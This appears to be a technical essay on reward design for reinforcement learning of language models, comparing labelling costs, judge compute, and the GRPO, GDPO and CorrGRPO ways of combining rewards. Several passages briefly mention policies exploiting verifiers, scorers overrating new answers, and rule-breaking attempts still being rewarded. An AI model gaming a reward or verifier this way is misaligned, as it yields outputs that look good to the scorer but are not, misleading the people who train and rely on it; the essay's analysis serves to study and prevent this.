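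Sampling continuations requires no human labels, but it takes a lot of generation. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight continuations per step, which comes to 640,000 continuations for this budget. In a ten-step attempt, a continuation from step 1 has nine steps left to write, one from step 2 has eight, and so on. Labelling one attempt therefore means writing 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 0) = 360 steps, the same number as in 36 new attempts.

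A binary search for the first error reduces the cost of labelling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) used a more adaptive version of that search to label the Epic50k dataset in about 260 hours on four A100 chips. That is about 1,040 GPU hours, or $2,100 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. Labelling only the examples about which the scorer is least certain also saves money. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) claims a record score on a test of finding errors this way, at 6% of the usual labelling cost, though it had to estimate some of the costs it compared.

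The compute a judge needs depends mostly on whether it marks the rubric's criteria together or separately. For each attempt, Shan and Shao count one call if the judge marks them all together, and one call per criterion if it marks them separately. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the speed of a judge with 8 billion parameters on a single H100 chip at about 627 calls a minute with short prompts, and 61 to 109 with prompts of 7,000 tokens. The table applies those speeds to 8,000 attempts and a rubric of ten criteria.

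| How the judges mark | Judges | Calls | GPU hours, short prompts | GPU hours, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 1 | 8,000 | 0.2 | 1.2–2.2 |
| All criteria in one call | 3 | 24,000 | 0.6 | 3.7–6.6 |
| One call per criterion | 1 | 80,000 | 2.1 | 12–22 |
| One call per criterion | 3 | 240,000 | 6.4 | 37–66 |

Even the last row costs at most about $130 at $2 an hour, but that covers only one pass through the prompts with a small judge. Separate calls also may not be worth ten times the price. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training with a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one score produced the better model.

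Using a judge doesn't have to slow training much. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with one judge call per finished attempt, generating the attempts took about 75% of each training step. A step took about 510 seconds whether the judge ran locally or through a commercial service, though an earlier run took 1,259 seconds per step because the service was congested. In one set of runs, the judge read only failed attempts, so calls per step fell from about 116 to 14 as the policy improved.

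Keeping a scorer current also takes money and time, and the time may matter more. The Skywork project had fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Baldo and colleagues retrained their preference model on about 15,000 pairs. At Skywork's pace, people would need five to seven and a half weeks to label that many, and the policy could change a great deal in that time.

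Shan and Shao propose checking a scorer for drift by having it re-mark a fixed set of answers at intervals:

drift = 1 − correlation between the current marks and the original marks

They haven't tested the idea. Rescoring old answers would catch a scorer whose standards had shifted after retraining. But a frozen scorer would give those answers the same marks every time, so the measured drift would be zero even if the policy had started producing new answers that the scorer overrates.

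### Seven weights to get wrong

Each signal also needs a weight. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write code with seven rewards:

reward = 0.05 format + 0.05 syntax + 0.05 compiles + 0.25 runs + 0.60 passes all tests + 0.30 similarity to the reference program + 0.20 speed

The speed reward counts only if the program passes. A program that fails the tests can therefore earn at most 0.70, and one that passes earns at least 1.00. If the designer raised the weight on similarity above 0.60, a near-copy of the reference program that failed the tests could outscore an original program that passed. GRPO cancels any overall rescaling of the reward, so one of the seven weights can stay fixed. Trying three values for each of the other six would take 729 training runs.

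Weights are hard to choose partly because rewards have different ranges. Hu and colleagues give an example with three rewards, one of which varies over a much larger range than the others and accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. GRPO divides by the square root of the total's variance, so this one reward largely determines the size of every update for that group.

### When adding rewards erases a distinction

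*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model makes two attempts at one prompt, with two rewards each worth 0 or 1, and the first attempt earns neither. If the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (using the sample standard deviation), so training reinforces an attempt that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns a single reward.

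Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

A = (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + (r₂ − mean of r₂) / (standard deviation of r₂)

A reward that is the same for every attempt contributes zero.

| Rewards earned by the two attempts | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None and one | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| None and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
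| One and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. The paper gives an example in which three attempts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. It claims that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. This is wrong when the two rewards have equal weights, because their normalised values are opposites and cancel.

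Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, programming and calling software tools. In tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. When they only removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

In mathematics, one reward was for a right answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers also tried a gate, which gave the length reward only to right answers. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the AIME.

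| Training | Right answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. The gate improved accuracy by about as much as GDPO did, and only the two together beat the untrained model, by 2.3 points, which is a small gain on a 30-problem test. Adjusting the weight on length was a poor substitute for the gate. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many responses went over the limit, probably because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics.

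In the programming experiments, the researchers added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. GDPO's bug rate on CodeContests, a set of contest problems, fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed also fell on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points.

Hu and colleagues found less benefit from GDPO over GRPO with their seven code rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two were within 0.2 points of each other for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. Their own method, CorrGRPO, beat both at every size. It keeps the weighted total but divides it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, so that no reward dominates just because its range is larger. In the NVIDIA example, CorrGRPO gives the second attempt +0.5 whether it earns one reward or both. Like GRPO, it doesn't distinguish between those two cases,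 yet it still did better than GDPO. This suggests that losing such distinctions may not be the main problem in practice.

Normalising each reward separately can also override the designer's priorities. Suppose half of a group of sixteen attempts have the right answer, and one of those eight is the only attempt that breaks the format. Normalised with the standard deviation from the GRPO formula, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Correct format scores only +0.26, but the one format error scores −3.87 because it is so rare. Even if the designer gives format half the weight of correctness, the right answer with the format error gets 1 − 1.94 = −0.94 and a wrong answer in the correct format gets −1 + 0.13 = −0.87, so training discourages the right answer slightly more.

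*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises the same concern about safety, since an attempt that breaks a safety rule can still have a positive total advantage if it does well on the other rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise calls this normalisation an implicit form of weighting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of one project's training runs, reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a reward gated on correctness. This is weak evidence against the method, because one variant ran out of memory and another was unstable. The account's advice to put secondary rewards behind a correctness gate still fits NVIDIA's own results.

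### Making rewards easier to design

Designers often tune a reward until it works in one situation, then find that the change has broken another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people design a separate reward for each situation. An algorithm then looks for a common reward θ under which all the resulting behaviour makes sense:

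P(θ given all the designs) ∝ P(θ) × product over situations of P(design given θ and the situation)

A design counts as likely under θ if the behaviour it produces earns a high reward according to θ. This allows for designers who are only roughly right in each case.

In the two main studies, 30 people set rewards for movement across a grid and 60 for a simulated robot arm. Each person used sliders to set the weights, once for each environment separately and once for all of them together. Setting them separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced regret, the true reward the robot loses in new environments by following an imperfect design, by 69.8%.

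The advantage was smaller in follow-up studies that varied the task, where the method took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. It did not significantly reduce the time needed when there were three, seven or nine environments instead of five. The participants could also see the behaviour they were meant to produce, whereas someone designing a reward for apology letters would first have to decide what a good letter is.

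Applying this directly to language models would take a lot of compute. To estimate how likely a design is, the algorithm has to find the best behaviour under many candidate rewards. A motion planner can do this for a robot arm, but for a language model each candidate could require its own training run.

Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024), in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, ask how few scores a designer can use without letting anything important get worse. Their motivating case is hospital ratings, where an agency has hundreds of measurements and wants to publish a short summary. Let f be a hospital's measurements and S(f) its scores. The scores are safe if, for any change from f to f′,

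S(f′) ≥ S(f) implies f′ ≥ f

where ≥ means at least as good on every item. If death rates from pneumonia and COVID always move together, one of them is enough. If reducing pneumonia deaths tends to increase the overuse of antibiotics, the agency needs both measures. Kabra and colleagues prove that a single score generally can't meet the condition, and give algorithms for finding the smallest set that does.

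This would let a company remove redundant criteria from a rubric and save judge calls, but there are two problems in training. First, the guarantee covers only changes in which no score falls, while GRPO needs a single number, such as the sum of the scores. If a policy moves from 5 and 5 on two criteria to 9 and 2, the sum rises from 10 to 11 even though the second score fell. The company could instead keep a new checkpoint only if no score has dropped. Second, criteria that move together may stop doing so once training rewards one of them, as often happens with length and helpfulness.

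### When the extra signal is worth it

Where a reliable program can check the result, a learned step scorer has to help more than extra attempts would. Extra attempts explained more than half of the gain in one test of PROF. Automated checks that take less compute than a learned scorer are a better first addition. In the code reward that Hu and colleagues used, the checks for syntax, compilation and running still distinguish a program that runs from one that doesn't when both fail the tests.

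Model developers' own reports describe similar mixtures. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with rule-based outcome rewards, length penalties and a reward for consistent language, to improve the model's reasoning and its work as an agent. For tasks that are hard to verify, Shan and Shao say that the 2026 report on DeepSeek-V4 describes training data with rubrics and a reward model that writes out its judgements. They add that the developers of GLM-5, another Chinese model, set criteria for chat and role-play that include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. Even a complete list of signals would not show that each one helped, and Shan and Shao warn that developers often document such practices only partially.

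When only a judge can score a task, the company has to pay for one, but adding a second and third may not be worth the money. If their errors are as correlated as those Kohli measured, three judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones but cost three times as much as one. A single stronger judge may be a better use of the money, because the policies exploited the stronger verifier much less in the rubric experiments.

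Better grading rubrics can also save compute. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained an agent to research questions and write reports, using 750 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. An earlier agent, DR Tulu, used 9,700. Part of that gap comes from different chips and from searching stored documents instead of the live web. But the newer agent also needed fewer attempts. It scored 67.1 after 38,400, while DR Tulu scored 66.5 after 256,000. The advantage persisted in tests that changed only how the researchers built the rubrics. The GPU hours don't include the work of building the rubrics.

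Extra signals can help most on long tasks where success is rare. If a policy succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts, only about 39 of the 1,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. The policy learns nothing from the other 961 when the result is the only reward. To get at least one success on half of the prompts, it would need about 139 attempts at each, or 17 times as much generation. Judging each attempt once takes far less compute, at 8,000 calls in all, and lets the trainer rank the failures. But in a group with no success, the judge's scores alone determine which attempts the update reinforces. A company that uses a judge this way should therefore budget for people to read a sample of attempts from each checkpoint.
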